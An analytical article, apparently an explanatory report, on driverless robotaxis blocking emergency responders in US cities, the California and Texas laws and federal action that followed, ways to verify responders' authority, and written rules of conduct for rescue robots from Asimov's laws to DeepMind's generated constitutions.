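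By Waymo's account, its car detected the ambulance in Nueces Street and yielded to it, but detection has failed elsewhere. In July 2026 the head of the US road-safety regulator complained that driverless cars had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, and said that such scenes are not rare "edge cases" (Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026)). Police1 also mentions a Waymo that drove through a standoff in Los Angeles while police held a suspect at gunpoint.

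In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin and backed over an empty fire hose. The firefighters then filled the hose with pressurised water, and the car was stuck. A person who sees a flat hose running from a fire engine to a house expects water to come through it, even if the hose looks harmless to drive over. A driverless car's software also needs to account for what is about to happen to objects like this.

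To follow a hand signal, the software has to track the positions of a person's arms over several frames, match the movement to a meaning such as "come on" or "stop", and determine whether the person is addressing this car or the one behind. It must also determine whether the person has the authority to overrule a traffic light. If the software mistakes a pedestrian waving to a friend for a police officer, the car may drive through a red light into crossing traffic and kill someone. Designers therefore have good reason to require strong evidence before a wave can override a traffic light.

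Austin's police have seen the result since July 2023. Lieutenant William White told the April meeting that driverless cars were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers". Obedience to the light can't fully explain the queue at Guadalupe, because the light went through several cycles and the cars didn't move even though they should have had green more than once. The people waving the cars on may have been part of the reason they stayed still, if the software treated the firefighters in the road as pedestrians to wait for or the street ahead as closed.

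### Working out where the fire engine wants to go

American drivers learn to pull over to the right and stop when they hear a siren. This works if the emergency vehicle is going straight past, but not if it is a fire engine about to turn into the driveway where the car has stopped, as may have happened at the Austin hotel. A human driver would guess where the engine is going from the angle of its wheels and the smoke behind the hotel.

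Software predicts other vehicles' movements too, mainly from their speed, their lane and what similar vehicles did in the past. Emergency vehicles break these patterns by using the wrong lane, stopping in the middle of the road, or reversing out of a street they have just entered. In the traffic break, the patrol cars were deliberately holding back traffic, but from their movement alone they could look like slow traffic with an open road ahead, which is normally a reason to overtake.

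The car must also predict what will happen after it moves, because backing out of one ambulance's way may put it in front of another. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on driverless-car safety, told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", and that machine learning performs worst in such situations. A human driver in Nueces Street could have driven onto the pavement or followed a shout from the crew without first having a complete plan.

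### When a safe stop blocks the road

A robotaxi has no driver to take over when its software can't continue the trip, so it enters a minimal risk condition, a stopped state meant to keep the danger low. This usually works in ordinary traffic, because a stationary car doesn't hit anyone and other vehicles can go round it. The stop causes a delay, but a few minutes' delay rarely hurts anyone.

Near an emergency, the same stop can seriously harm someone the car's sensors can't detect, such as the patient an ambulance is trying to reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing a turn at walking pace carries a 1% chance of bumping into somebody and doing 10 units of harm, which is an expected harm of 0.1 units. The car should stop if a three-minute delay would do ordinary drivers 0.03 units of harm in total, but it should finish the turn if the delay would do a critically ill patient 15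 units of harm, even if the chance of a bump were somewhat higher. The road, the speed and the car are the same in both cases, so a car following a rule based only on collision risk would do the same thing in both.

A three-minute delay is realistic, since Waymo says the episode in Nueces Street lasted just under three minutes. If the chance of surviving an untreated cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10% each minute, a delay of that length would reduce it by between 20 and 27%. This assumes that the ambulance has no way round, although the one in Austin did.

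Waymo describes the stop in Austin as yielding, not as a minimal risk condition. Engineers would look for the fault in different parts of the software depending on which it was, but the car blocks the ambulance either way.

Under SAE J3016, the industry standard that sorts automated driving into levels, a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says he has spent four years pressing for a "floor" in the standard, a limit on how bad a stopping place can be and still count as minimal risk. He says a car should arguably count as level 3 if it pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, to wait for remote help. On that reading, a company whose cars regularly do this would be overstating their independence.

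A minimum standard for stopping would improve stops in general, but it would have to account for who else needs the road. For example, a kerbside space is usually a good place to wait, but not if it is in front of a fire station.

### Waiting for a remote worker

Waymo's remote assistants are company staff who help its cars from a distance but don't steer them. In uncertain situations, the car's software sends an assistant a specific question. The assistant answers or suggests a route, and the software does the driving. Axios reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for the whole fleet, or one for every 43 cars. Half work in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines. A separate, more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions and police.

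This arrangement works while few cars need help at once, but in a disaster many cars request it together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation first, and a backlog of requests built up. Waymo later told the city that the system had been overwhelmed, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at SF City Hall about vehicles' actions*.

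If 1,000 cars each send one question at the same moment, and each of 70 assistants needs a minute per answer, the last car waits 15 minutes. Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order of the answers also matters, because a car at the back of a jam can't move until the car in front has been freed. Smith also says that the cars may have rejected the advice they got, or that the power cut may have taken down the wireless network they needed.

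Responders can contact the company separately through a telephone hotline or the car's speakers. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which relays a report by *Wired*, says that connecting could take up to three minutes, and that one caller in San Francisco waited 53 minutes on the hotline. The 53-minute wait is a single extreme case, but three minutes is already too long for a crew on the way to a cardiac arrest. In Dallas, the wait continued after the assistant had answered.

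Remote human assistants can also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin illegally passed a school bus because a remote assistant had wrongly told it that it could, according to a preliminary federal finding reported by The Texas Tribune. At an emergency scene, the assistant sees only what the car's cameras show, while the firefighter beside the car knows which street the next engine will use, so it would make sense for the firefighter's instruction to take priority once the assistant has seen the uniform.

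### Taking the wheel

If everything else fails, an officer can drive the car away. In Austin, an officer did this about a minute and a half after he arrived. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas road-safety campaign group, told the Tribune that no such system had existed four years earlier. In San Francisco in 2023, crews sometimes had to wait for a company employee to move the car, and in one case a firefighter smashed a window.

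A human driver can also do things the software may not be allowed to do. After a fire beside Interstate 280 in 2025, a Highway Patrol officer phoned Waymo, got permission to take over its car, and drove it the wrong way off the freeway to a car park, according to The Almanac (2025). This was a sensible route because the police controlled the road.

Manual takeover still occupies a responder. The officer in Nueces Street was at a mass shooting and spent about 90 seconds parking a taxi. Manual takeover also requires a car with a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla designed its Cybercab without either, and Austin's responders have trained on it (Leh, 2026, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*). Crews need another way to move cars like this immediately, such as a control that rolls the car slowly forwards or backwards.

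### Weighing complaints against crash records

It is hard to tell how common cases like these are. Austin's public log held 248 reports about driverless cars from all companies between 2023 and late April 2026. They include near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored officers, and the city does not verify them. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) counted 172 reports about Waymo since July 2024, of which the city classed about a third as safety issues. The log misses unreported incidents, and it grows when more cars arrive or when a viral video prompts people to complain.

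*San Francisco police back the fire chief's complaint* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports Waymo's statement that its cars met an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles and had driven more than 2 million miles without a driver. That makes about 20,000 encounters, and Waymo said "the vast majority" passed without issue. Dividing the fire department's 39 reports by this total, the best available, would give a failure rate of about 0.2%. But the miles include Phoenix and earlier years, while the reports include Cruise's cars and cover only what firefighters in one city had time to write down. The true rate could be several times higher or lower.

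Both sides could cite even a 0.2% failure rate. The company could fairly say that 998 in 1,000 encounters with emergency vehicles go well. But a fleet of 3,000 cars would have six failures a day if each car drove 100 miles a day and met emergency vehicles as often as in 2023.

We have no baseline for how often human drivers hold up ambulances, though some freeze in front of them and others don't hear the siren. Ambulances could carry cameras that record every vehicle that delays them. If driverless cars made up 2% of the traffic on those streets but 6% of the vehicles that caused a delay, they would be about three times as likely as other vehicles to cause one. The cameras should also record how long each delay lasts, because a confused human driver will usually move within seconds if the crew shouts, while a driverless car may not.

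The companies' best evidence concerns crashes. In Waymo's published comparisons, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution told the Tribune that driverless cars already have a much lower fatality rate. Other figures are weaker. The Tribune compares 15,872 crashes in Travis County in 2024 with two that the city of Austin recorded involving a self-driving car, but very few such cars were on the road that year, and the comparison doesn't adjust for miles driven. In 2023 Cruise cited 2 million miles without a life-threatening injury. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so 2 million miles without a death would be normal for them too.

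Crash statistics also don't capture the responders' complaint, because a car that stops in front of an ambulance has not crashed. A car that stops whenever its software is in doubt may even block more streets while hitting fewer people. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports wants companies that can't handle sirens in a crisis to take their cars off the road until they can. If the cars do prevent injuries, removing them would lead to more crashes. Quickly setting up a large enough geofence to keep the cars away from an emergency would preserve most of the safety benefit, because emergency scenes cover only a small part of a city at any time.

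Waymo also points to its training, saying it has taught more than 35,000 responders at over 150 agencies in person. The officer in Austin followed the company's guide, and it worked. In Dallas, emergency officials told the Tribune in March that they were still working out their protocols, and in May a constable was shouting "go forward" at an empty car. Training probably helps responders work around the fault, but it doesn't make the fault less frequent. Jalopnik's writer, who has trained as a first responder, found that Waymo's slides explain how to disable a car but offer little beyond a phone number for one that doesn't respond.

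By 2026 officials in both cities thought the cars were getting worse. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, told federal regulators in a private meeting that she saw "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon". The quotation comes from Jalopnik's account of a *Wired* report, and Jalopnik wrongly places the Austin shooting in San Francisco, so the details need some caution. Carroll was describing particular faults that had gone away and come back. Fleet growth doesn't explain that as easily as it would explain a rise in total incidents, which could happen even if each car had improved. A software change that fixes one behaviour can bring back another across the whole fleet.

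Waymo also changed its software in November 2025 after complaints that its cars were passing stopped school buses in Austin, but the violations continued. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket.

Waymo's cars log what their sensors detect, so the company could settle much of this argument by publishing, for each city and month, how many emergency vehicles its cars met, how often a crew had to stop or go round one of the cars, and how long these delays lasted. San Francisco complained in 2023 that neither company disclosed such counts.

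## Laws that make autonomous vehicles answer to responders

On 28 April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules for autonomous vehicles that require companies to report some of the figures San Francisco lacked in 2023. Companies must report every month on driverless cars that got stuck in a traffic lane, including whether a car was blocking an emergency vehicle or interfering at an emergency scene, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, this duty starts 120 days after the rules take effect, which means late August if they took effect on the day of adoption.

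Many delays will still go unreported. A car counts as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. If it blocks an ambulance for three minutes and then moves on a remote assistant's advice, the company doesn't have to report the delay. The queue of Waymos after the Austin shooting would probably not have counted.

### California's deadlines

The duties towards responders come from a 2024 law, AB 1777, and took effect on 1 July 2026. The text, as published by FindLaw (2025), covers vehicles operating with no human operator on board and requires four things of the company:

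- It must run a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on the road, and a person must pick up within 30 seconds.
- Each car needs a two-way voice link, through which an official standing nearby can reach a remote worker within 30 seconds.
- If a car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it.
- Within two minutes of receiving an "emergency geofencing message", the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official who sends the message decides how long the closure lasts and can extend it.

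Heavy commercial vehicles are exempt from the voice-link and override duties.

It is reasonable to require companies to answer responders' calls within 30 seconds. The Assembly paper reports that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and dispatchers called the company 31 times. If all 31 calls had come within one hour and each had taken ten minutes, about five workers would have been busy on average. By the standard queueing formula for call centres, a team of ten would have kept only about 3% of callers waiting longer than 30 seconds.

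But the deadline applies only to answering. The remote worker must have "the ability" to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it, but the law sets no deadline for these actions. In Dallas, the constable spent most of his wait already talking to an assistant.

The override duty doesn't require a company to build an override into a car without a steering wheel. It also names police and firefighters but not paramedics, so an ambulance crew may have to ask the remote worker for permission to move a car that is blocking them.

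The California DMV weakened the geofencing duty while writing its rules. An earlier draft (California DMV, 2026) prohibited autonomous vehicles from operating in a closed area until the agency that closed it let traffic resume. The final version requires the company to "issue direction" to its fleet, so a company can meet the two-minute deadline while its cars are still inside the area. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft went further than AB 1777, and the department agreed. The DMV's public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes a stricter rule: cars must leave the area and may not enter it, and a company whose cars enter may have its permit restricted or suspended. In court, a company would presumably rely on the regulation's narrower wording.

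San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected to another change, the DMV's decision to require an indicator only inside the cabin. The DMV had proposed one on the outside of each car to show responders whether it was driving itself and whether it would stay put, but changed the requirement after industry comments. A firefighter who wants to walk in front of a stopped car needs that information before she reaches the window.

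Companies that apply to test driverless cars must also certify that their software is "designed to detect and respond to" active emergency vehicles and first responders, as traffic law requires. The certification covers only the software's design, and the rule sets no minimum level of performance, such as the share of sirens a car must detect.

### Tickets without fines

A driverless car has no driver for police to ticket, so California created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". An officer who sees a car break a traffic law fills in the notice and leaves it with the car's registration papers. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent because the car might have injured someone. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752* (Public.Law, 2025), the company can contest the notice, which creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

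The Assembly paper points out that the law specifies no penalty and doesn't require the police to send the DMV copies of the notices, so the department relies on companies to submit the ones they receive. Police departments could catch any that companies fail to submit by keeping copies and comparing them with the DMV's list once a month. The paper also gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for the notices, whereas Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, gives 1 July. January can't be right, because the notices depended on regulations that the DMV adopted only in April.

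Philip Koopman told ABC7 that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that recording violations might be enough if it leads to consequences (ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Losing all or part of a permit is a more serious penalty. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. It can now also limit a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person in the car. The freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 was one such restriction.

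The DMV must normally give 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard", which is defined to include a substantial likelihood of making a severe injury worse. This matters because a car that blocks an ambulance usually injures nobody itself but can make the patient's condition worse.

### Texas: authorisation and a plan

Texas mainly regulates who may operate. *S.B. No. 2807* requires a company that carries passengers or goods without a driver to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). The company must also give the state's public safety department a plan explaining how emergency crews can reach a support specialist, remove and tow the vehicle, and tell whether it is driving itself. The law sets no deadline for answering a call and doesn't mention geofencing. TxDMV set the start date as 28 May 2026 or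 90 days after the public safety department's rules took effect, whichever came later.

Operating without the authorisation or the plan is a Class B misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence. A company that has both doesn't commit this offence when its car blocks a fire engine. Ordinary traffic tickets do go to the company, so Texas deals with the absence of a driver more simply than California does.

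TxDMV can suspend an authorisation immediately if the company fails to update its documents. If a vehicle is dangerous, however, the department must first send a notice with its evidence and allow a reasonable time for repairs. A company that then loses its authorisation can ask for a hearing, and gets the authorisation back automatically if the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the final decision.

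The department can also act only if serious bodily injury has resulted or is likely. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), a sheet for police, says this includes a substantial risk of death. Blocking an ambulance might qualify, but Texas would have to show that the car's behaviour was likely to cause the harm. This is easier to show under California's wording, which covers worsening an injury.

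Both states define a minimal risk condition only by the risk of a crash, so a car blocking an ambulance can meet the definition. Texas also bars its cities from regulating how autonomous vehicles operate, so the 300-metre zone that Austin expects around a major emergency depends on the companies' cooperation.

### The federal letter of 8 July 2026

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about what it called a "clear pattern" of interference with responders. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency told them to focus their resources on the problem immediately and reminded them that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail. NHTSA said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions, and warned that it would use its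 enforcement powers against any that left significant safety problems unsolved.

The letter named no companies and specified no penalties, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026). It is unclear what the developers proposed in reply or whether NHTSA has penalised anyone over the letter. The agency's usual power is to order a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect. It could do so here if it showed that a car's failure to get out of the way is a defect rather than a series of unlucky encounters, which may be why the letter stresses a pattern.

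RTTNews reports that NHTSA is also working on updates to federal standards that could drop the requirement for steering wheels and pedals in fully driverless vehicles. This could make it harder for responders to move the car, so any exemption should require another control they can use.

### What cities want and why companies object

San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan wants the city to charge a "cost recovery fee" when an autonomous vehicle impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. In July 2026 the city attorney was still drafting the measure, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect later in the year (ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026)). Mariano Elias of the fire department told ABC7 that engines had ended up "nose to nose" with Waymos that recognised the siren and stopped. He also said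 that scanning the code on a car to report a problem works only some of the time.

The fee should be higher for obstruction than for false reports. A high charge for obstruction gives companies a reason to clear the road quickly. If false reports also carried a high charge, a remote worker might hesitate to call an ambulance for a passenger who is probably asleep but may be unconscious.

San Diego's council passed a resolution on 14 September 2026, the month Waymo launched there. In it, the council asked the state for more local control over robotaxis, asked the airport authority to ban them, and supported a federal bill that would create new emergency-response requirements (KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). The bill had not become law at that point, and the resolution does not bind any company.

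Waymo's Adam Lane called the resolution premature and said the company had already trained nearly 300 of the city's responders. Councilmember Marni von Wilpert complained that local officials had no chance to design policies before the service arrived. The state had approved the service over a formal protest from the local transit agency. Waymo is right that San Diego had almost no experience of its own to judge by. But its cars had already blocked crews elsewhere, and waiting for local evidence would mean waiting until one of San Diego's own ambulances got stuck.

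Companies also commonly object that they will face a patchwork of duties if every city writes its own rules. This is a good argument against having many different kinds of override, which would also hinder responders, since crews often help in neighbouring towns and may meet cars from several companies in one night. It is a much weaker argument against local closures, because only the people at the scene know which streets they need. California largely meets the objection with one state-wide procedure that local officials can trigger. Texas avoids the patchwork by excluding its cities from rule-making, but provides little in place of local rules.

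### How a machine can tell who is in charge

California's law defines an "emergency response official" as including, "but not limited to", dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. It doesn't specify how these people should prove who they are, so a remote worker, who must answer a call within 30 seconds, has no legal standard for deciding whether to believe the caller.

Article 6 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968), which most European countries have joined but the United States has not, gives the instructions of officials directing traffic priority over signs, traffic lights and ordinary traffic rules. It also requires these officials to be easily identifiable from a distance by day and night. The drafters had human drivers in mind, but the identification requirement would suit autonomous vehicles too. Responders could wear a reflective pattern that every manufacturer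 trains its software to recognise.

Engineers have four main ways to check a person's authority. The delays below are rough estimates:

| Method | Delay for a real responder | How an impostor could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a uniform and gestures | A few seconds | Buying a vest or a costume |
| A call from a dispatch centre | One to three minutes | Faking the centre's number |
| A digital credential | A second or two | Stealing a device before anyone cancels it |
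| A physical override | Seconds for a button, a minute or more to drive | Getting into the car |

Uniform recognition is fast and needs no network, but it can mistake a road worker in a yellow vest for a responder and miss a detective in plain clothes or a volunteer firefighter who came straight from home. The software should therefore use the whole scene. A man in a helmet beside a fire engine with its lights on is almost certainly a firefighter, and a fire engine is much harder to fake than a helmet. A remote worker can make the same judgement from the car's cameras. Asking for a badge number, as the assistant did in Dallas, adds little unless the company can look it up, because anyone can invent one.

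A call from a dispatch centre is slower, because the responder has to radio the dispatcher, who then phones the company. To rule out a faked number, the company can call back on one it already has, which adds perhaps half a minute. That delay is acceptable when one call can redirect a hundred cars, but not when a single car is blocking an ambulance. Under AB 1777, when an official asks to start sending geofencing messages, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. The two sides could use that time to agree on call-back numbers and codes, although the law doesn't require it.

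With a digital credential, a fire department would put a secret key in each engine or crew phone. The car sends the device a random number, the device signs it with the key, and the car checks the signature against a stored list of approved departments. Each request uses a new number, so an impostor can't reuse a recorded reply. This works even when the mobile network is down. Enrolment is difficult because the United States has thousands of separate police and fire departments, and a small-town department may not be on the list when its crew comes to help. A credential also proves only that someone works for a department, so it can't show whether an off-duty officer has a valid reason to move a taxi outside his house.

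A physical override may not need to check who is using it if it limits what they can do. For example, a button on the outside could let the car roll at walking pace for up to 20 metres while still stopping for people in its path. A thief would gain almost nothing from this, and a paramedic could use it without an account, a phone signal or a steering wheel. Full manual driving carries a greater risk of theft because whoever gets it can take the car anywhere.

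### Which orders need proof

How long a check may reasonably take depends on the order. Let $p$ be the probability that the person giving it is a real responder, $c$ the harm from each minute that a real responder waits, and $H$ the harm from obeying an impostor. If a check takes $t$ minutes and catches every impostor, it does less harm than obeying immediately only when

$$p\,c\,t < (1-p)\,H, \quad\text{or}\quad t < \frac{(1-p)\,H}{p\,c}.$$

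Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the people giving orders are real responders and that each minute of delay does 5 units of harm. If an impostor could do only 1 unit of harm, by making the car move a few metres, a check should take no more than about 0.6 seconds. If an impostor could do 100 units of harm, by driving off with a passenger, the check could take up to about 63 seconds and still be worthwhile.

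This suggests a rough order of proof:

- "Move away" or "back up" needs almost none. The car should obey anyone who plausibly looks like a responder, provided that its sensors show a clear path and it breaks no important traffic rule. It can always move back.
- "Stop" also needs little proof at first, because the person may have seen a danger that the car has missed. The car should then ask a remote worker whether it still needs to stay there.
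- "Go through the red light" or "drive the wrong way" needs stronger evidence, such as a marked police car in view or a remote worker's confirmation, because a mistake could cause a head-on crash.
- "Keep all your cars out of this district" should come from a dispatch centre or carry a credential. A false message could strand hundreds of passengers or push traffic into streets that real crews are using.
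- "Open the doors" or "let me drive" needs the most proof when a passenger is inside. A man who blocks a robotaxi at night and claims to be a police officer may be trying to reach the woman in the back seat. If the car is empty, the main risk is theft, and the remote worker can let the person drive while checking who they are.

A car that is on fire is an exception to the last rule, and its doors should open for anyone.

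People will learn to exploit cars that obey orders easily. According to the Assembly paper, activists in San Francisco found in 2023 that they could immobilise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. If pranksters start waving cars out of parking spaces, $p$ falls and a longer check becomes reasonable. Companies would have some protection, because the cars film everyone who gives them orders and pretending to be a police officer is already a crime.

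Companies also have a legal reason to be too cautious about obeying orders. If a car obeys an impostor and hits someone, the victim will sue the company, but if a car makes an ambulance three minutes late, it is hard to prove what the delay did to the patient. Legislators could correct this imbalance by protecting companies from liability when their cars follow a plausible order to move a short distance, and by setting a deadline for moving the car as well as for answering responders' calls.

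## Written rules of conduct and robots run by language models

The law can require a company to answer a firefighter's call within 30 seconds, but it doesn't settle what a robot should do when a firefighter orders it to leave a room where a casualty still needs its help. Designers can settle some of this in advance by writing rules of conduct. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that one reason roboticists had in 2009 for not building Isaac Asimov's laws into a robot was that the laws are in English. Large language models can process rules in English, so researchers can now test whether written rules make robots behave better.

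### From Asimov's laws to Murphy and Woods's

Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", rank three duties. A robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless that would break the first duty, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In the story, a robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool, and runs in circles because its duty to obey and its duty to protect itself balance each other. It stops only when a human walks into the same danger and needs protection.

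Robin Murphy, whose group recorded how rescue robots fail in the field, and David Woods of Ohio State University proposed a replacement in 2009. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of her rescue-robotics centre, Murphy explained that people were using Asimov's laws as a serious framework for discussing how humans and robots should interact. Rescue robots are an obvious case, because they have people both behind them and in front of them. The replacement laws are, in slightly simplified form:

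1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can also hand over control smoothly to others.

Asimov made the robot responsible for safety, whereas Murphy and Woods gave that responsibility to the people who build and deploy it. They pointed out that a robot is legally a product, so after an accident people will look for whoever set it up or failed to stop it. They also wanted designers to plan for the loss of radio contact, which is certain to happen at an unpredictable time, and to fit robots with recorders like an aircraft's black box.

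The law about roles replaces the requirement to obey any human. A robot can follow a commander's order, answer a bystander's question, and politely ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. A person's role also affects how the robot should communicate with them, since a trained crew may use gestures while a stranger needs plain speech. People without authority still deserve a response. Ten years before Cogo Guebara pressed the useless button in Huntington Park, Murphy and Woods asked whether a bystander would recognise that a robot in a public place offered a way to report a crime or a fire.

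In *Want responsible robotics?* (2009), Woods illustrates handover with a robot that shouldn't drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to. Software that always refused would protect the machine but fail a person who had a good reason for the order. Control can also pass from the human to the machine, since aircraft software may override a pilot when there is too little time for a human to react. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand when control should transfer and to whom. By this standard, the Dallas constable's three and a half minutes with a stranded Waymo was a bad handover.

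*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (IEEE Intelligent Systems, 2016) objects that Murphy and Woods's laws, like Asimov's, assume that a robot can make moral decisions. Murphy and Woods had themselves criticised Asimov for this assumption. The objection is fair when two people's roles conflict, because someone then has to judge which response is appropriate. It is weaker if the fire service and the designers have already made that judgement and the robot only has to recognise which case it is in.

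Rescue robots also raise concerns that none of these laws mentions directly. In a scoping review, *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics*, Battistuzzi and colleagues (2021) grouped the concerns in the literature under seven themes: fairness and discrimination, false or excessive expectations, the replacement of human workers, privacy, responsibility, safety, and trust. Several of these appear in the cases above. Camera-based pulse readings tend to be weaker on darker skin, a fairness concern, and the robot dog that promised a casualty a medic created a false expectation. In an emergency, two of these concerns may require opposite actions, and the list doesn't rank them.

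### A casualty, a firefighter and a sister

In an invented scene, a robot is pressing a dressing into a wound in Emil's groin, where a tourniquet won't fit, after a gas explosion in a block of flats. A paramedic positioned the robot's arm and went to fetch a stretcher. Emil's sister, Rosa, is kneeling beside him. A firefighter appears in the smoky doorway and shouts at the robot to get out, and Rosa begs it to stay. The robot has no doubt that the firefighter is genuine.

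A designer might give the robot one of three rules:

- Strict obedience: do what an authorised responder says, immediately.
- Save the person in front of you: stay until somebody takes over the casualty's care.
- Report, then obey: tell the responder any fact that might change the order, and follow the order if she repeats it.

The right response depends on facts that the robot, the firefighter or both may not know:

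| The fact | Strict obedience | Save the person in front of you | Report, then obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firefighter can't see the wound | Emil bleeds to death | Emil lives | She withdraws the order |
| The robot blocks the only way to six people | The crew gets through, but Emil may die | Emil lives, but the six have to wait | The crew gets through a few seconds later, and Rosa presses on the wound |
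| The ceiling may fall, and nobody needs the route | The robot is safe, but Emil may die | Emil has a chance, but Rosa may stay too | The firefighter takes Rosa out and leaves the robot |
| The paramedic told the robot to hold on | The robot abandons a patient against medical instructions | The robot happens to follow the paramedic | The firefighter learns of the conflict |

The argument for strict obedience is that the firefighter usually knows more about the building than the robot does, and a commander can't plan around robots that dispute orders. But from the doorway she may see only the robot's back and assume it is filming. In that case, she wouldn't know that her order would lead to a man's death.

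A robot that always saves the person in front of it avoids this mistake but can't take account of people it can't see. It would also stay with the first badly injured casualty it found, no matter how many others needed it more, which defeats the purpose of triage.

Reporting first is better than either, because it combines what the robot knows with what the firefighter knows. The robot could say, "I am holding a severe bleed. He may die if I let go." If the firefighter repeats the order but lets Rosa stay, the robot can show Rosa where to press as it withdraws.

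How much delay is worth accepting depends on how often firefighters give orders without knowing something important. Suppose they do so in one order out of twenty, that obeying such an order always kills one person, and that firefighters always correct the order once they know. Out of 1,000 orders, strict obedience would lead to 50 deaths. Reporting first would save lives overall if the delay killed fewer than 50 people in the other 950 cases, or about one person in 5% of them.

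This rule can still fail, since the firefighter may not hear the report through her mask. The robot should therefore also send the report by radio and have a set response to silence. By default, it could reasonably keep pressing for ten seconds and then ask the commander, unless someone is visibly waiting to get past. If the firefighter points at the door again, that counts as repeating the order.

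A robot's report may also be wrong. If it mistakes a red jacket for blood, it could persuade a firefighter to stay in a room that is about to collapse. The robot should say what it has observed, such as "the dressing has soaked through twice", as well as what it concludes. If it objects to every order, crews will stop listening, so it should speak up only when a life may depend on the answer.

For orders that leave no time for a report, a fire service could agree on a special command that makes a robot move first and report afterwards. The ordinary evacuation signal is a poor choice because it exists to save the lives of the crew. The Los Angeles fire department was willing to lose a robot but not a firefighter. By that reasoning, a robot that is keeping someone alive and blocking nobody should stay when the crew leaves, if the commander has approved this in advance, because leaving would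 risk that person's life to save a machine.

When the paramedic and the firefighter disagree, reporting the conflict to both of them doesn't resolve it. Following the latest order would make the robot switch back and forth, and following the earliest would make it ignore new information. Rank doesn't help either, since a fire captain doesn't outrank a paramedic on how to treat a wound. The Incident Command System's principle of one supervisor per person would work here. The robot should report the conflicting orders to its one supervisor and meanwhile do whatever is easiest to undo. In Emil's case that usually means continuing to press, because the robot can let go later but can't reverse blood loss.

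### Rules made from pictures and hospital records

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind automatically generated sets of safety rules for robots, which they call constitutions. The rules are written in ordinary language, and engineers place them at the start of a model's instructions so that the model can check whether an action would break one.

The process for making rules starts with ordinary pictures of homes and offices from cameras on robots or people:

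1. A vision-language model suggests a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. The vision-language model writes several possible situations for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each.
4. It also writes rules that would prevent the bad actions, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.
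5. Software goes through the resulting rules and adds each one to the constitution only if it is new and doesn't conflict with the others.

The researchers also had a model look for exceptions to the rules. For example, a robot that strictly followed Asimov's ban on injuring humans might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The model therefore amended the rule to minimise harm, then repeated the process with the amended rule.

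The same method can derive rules from injury reports, but in the published tests all the generated constitutions came from pictures, and the researchers used the injury reports for test questions. The reports come from a US system that collects data from about 100 hospital emergency departments. A model rewrote cases from 2023 as short situations described by the injured person or by someone nearby, such as a parent. In one, a 51-year-old man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the model being tested must say whether forgetting to use the guard is undesirable.

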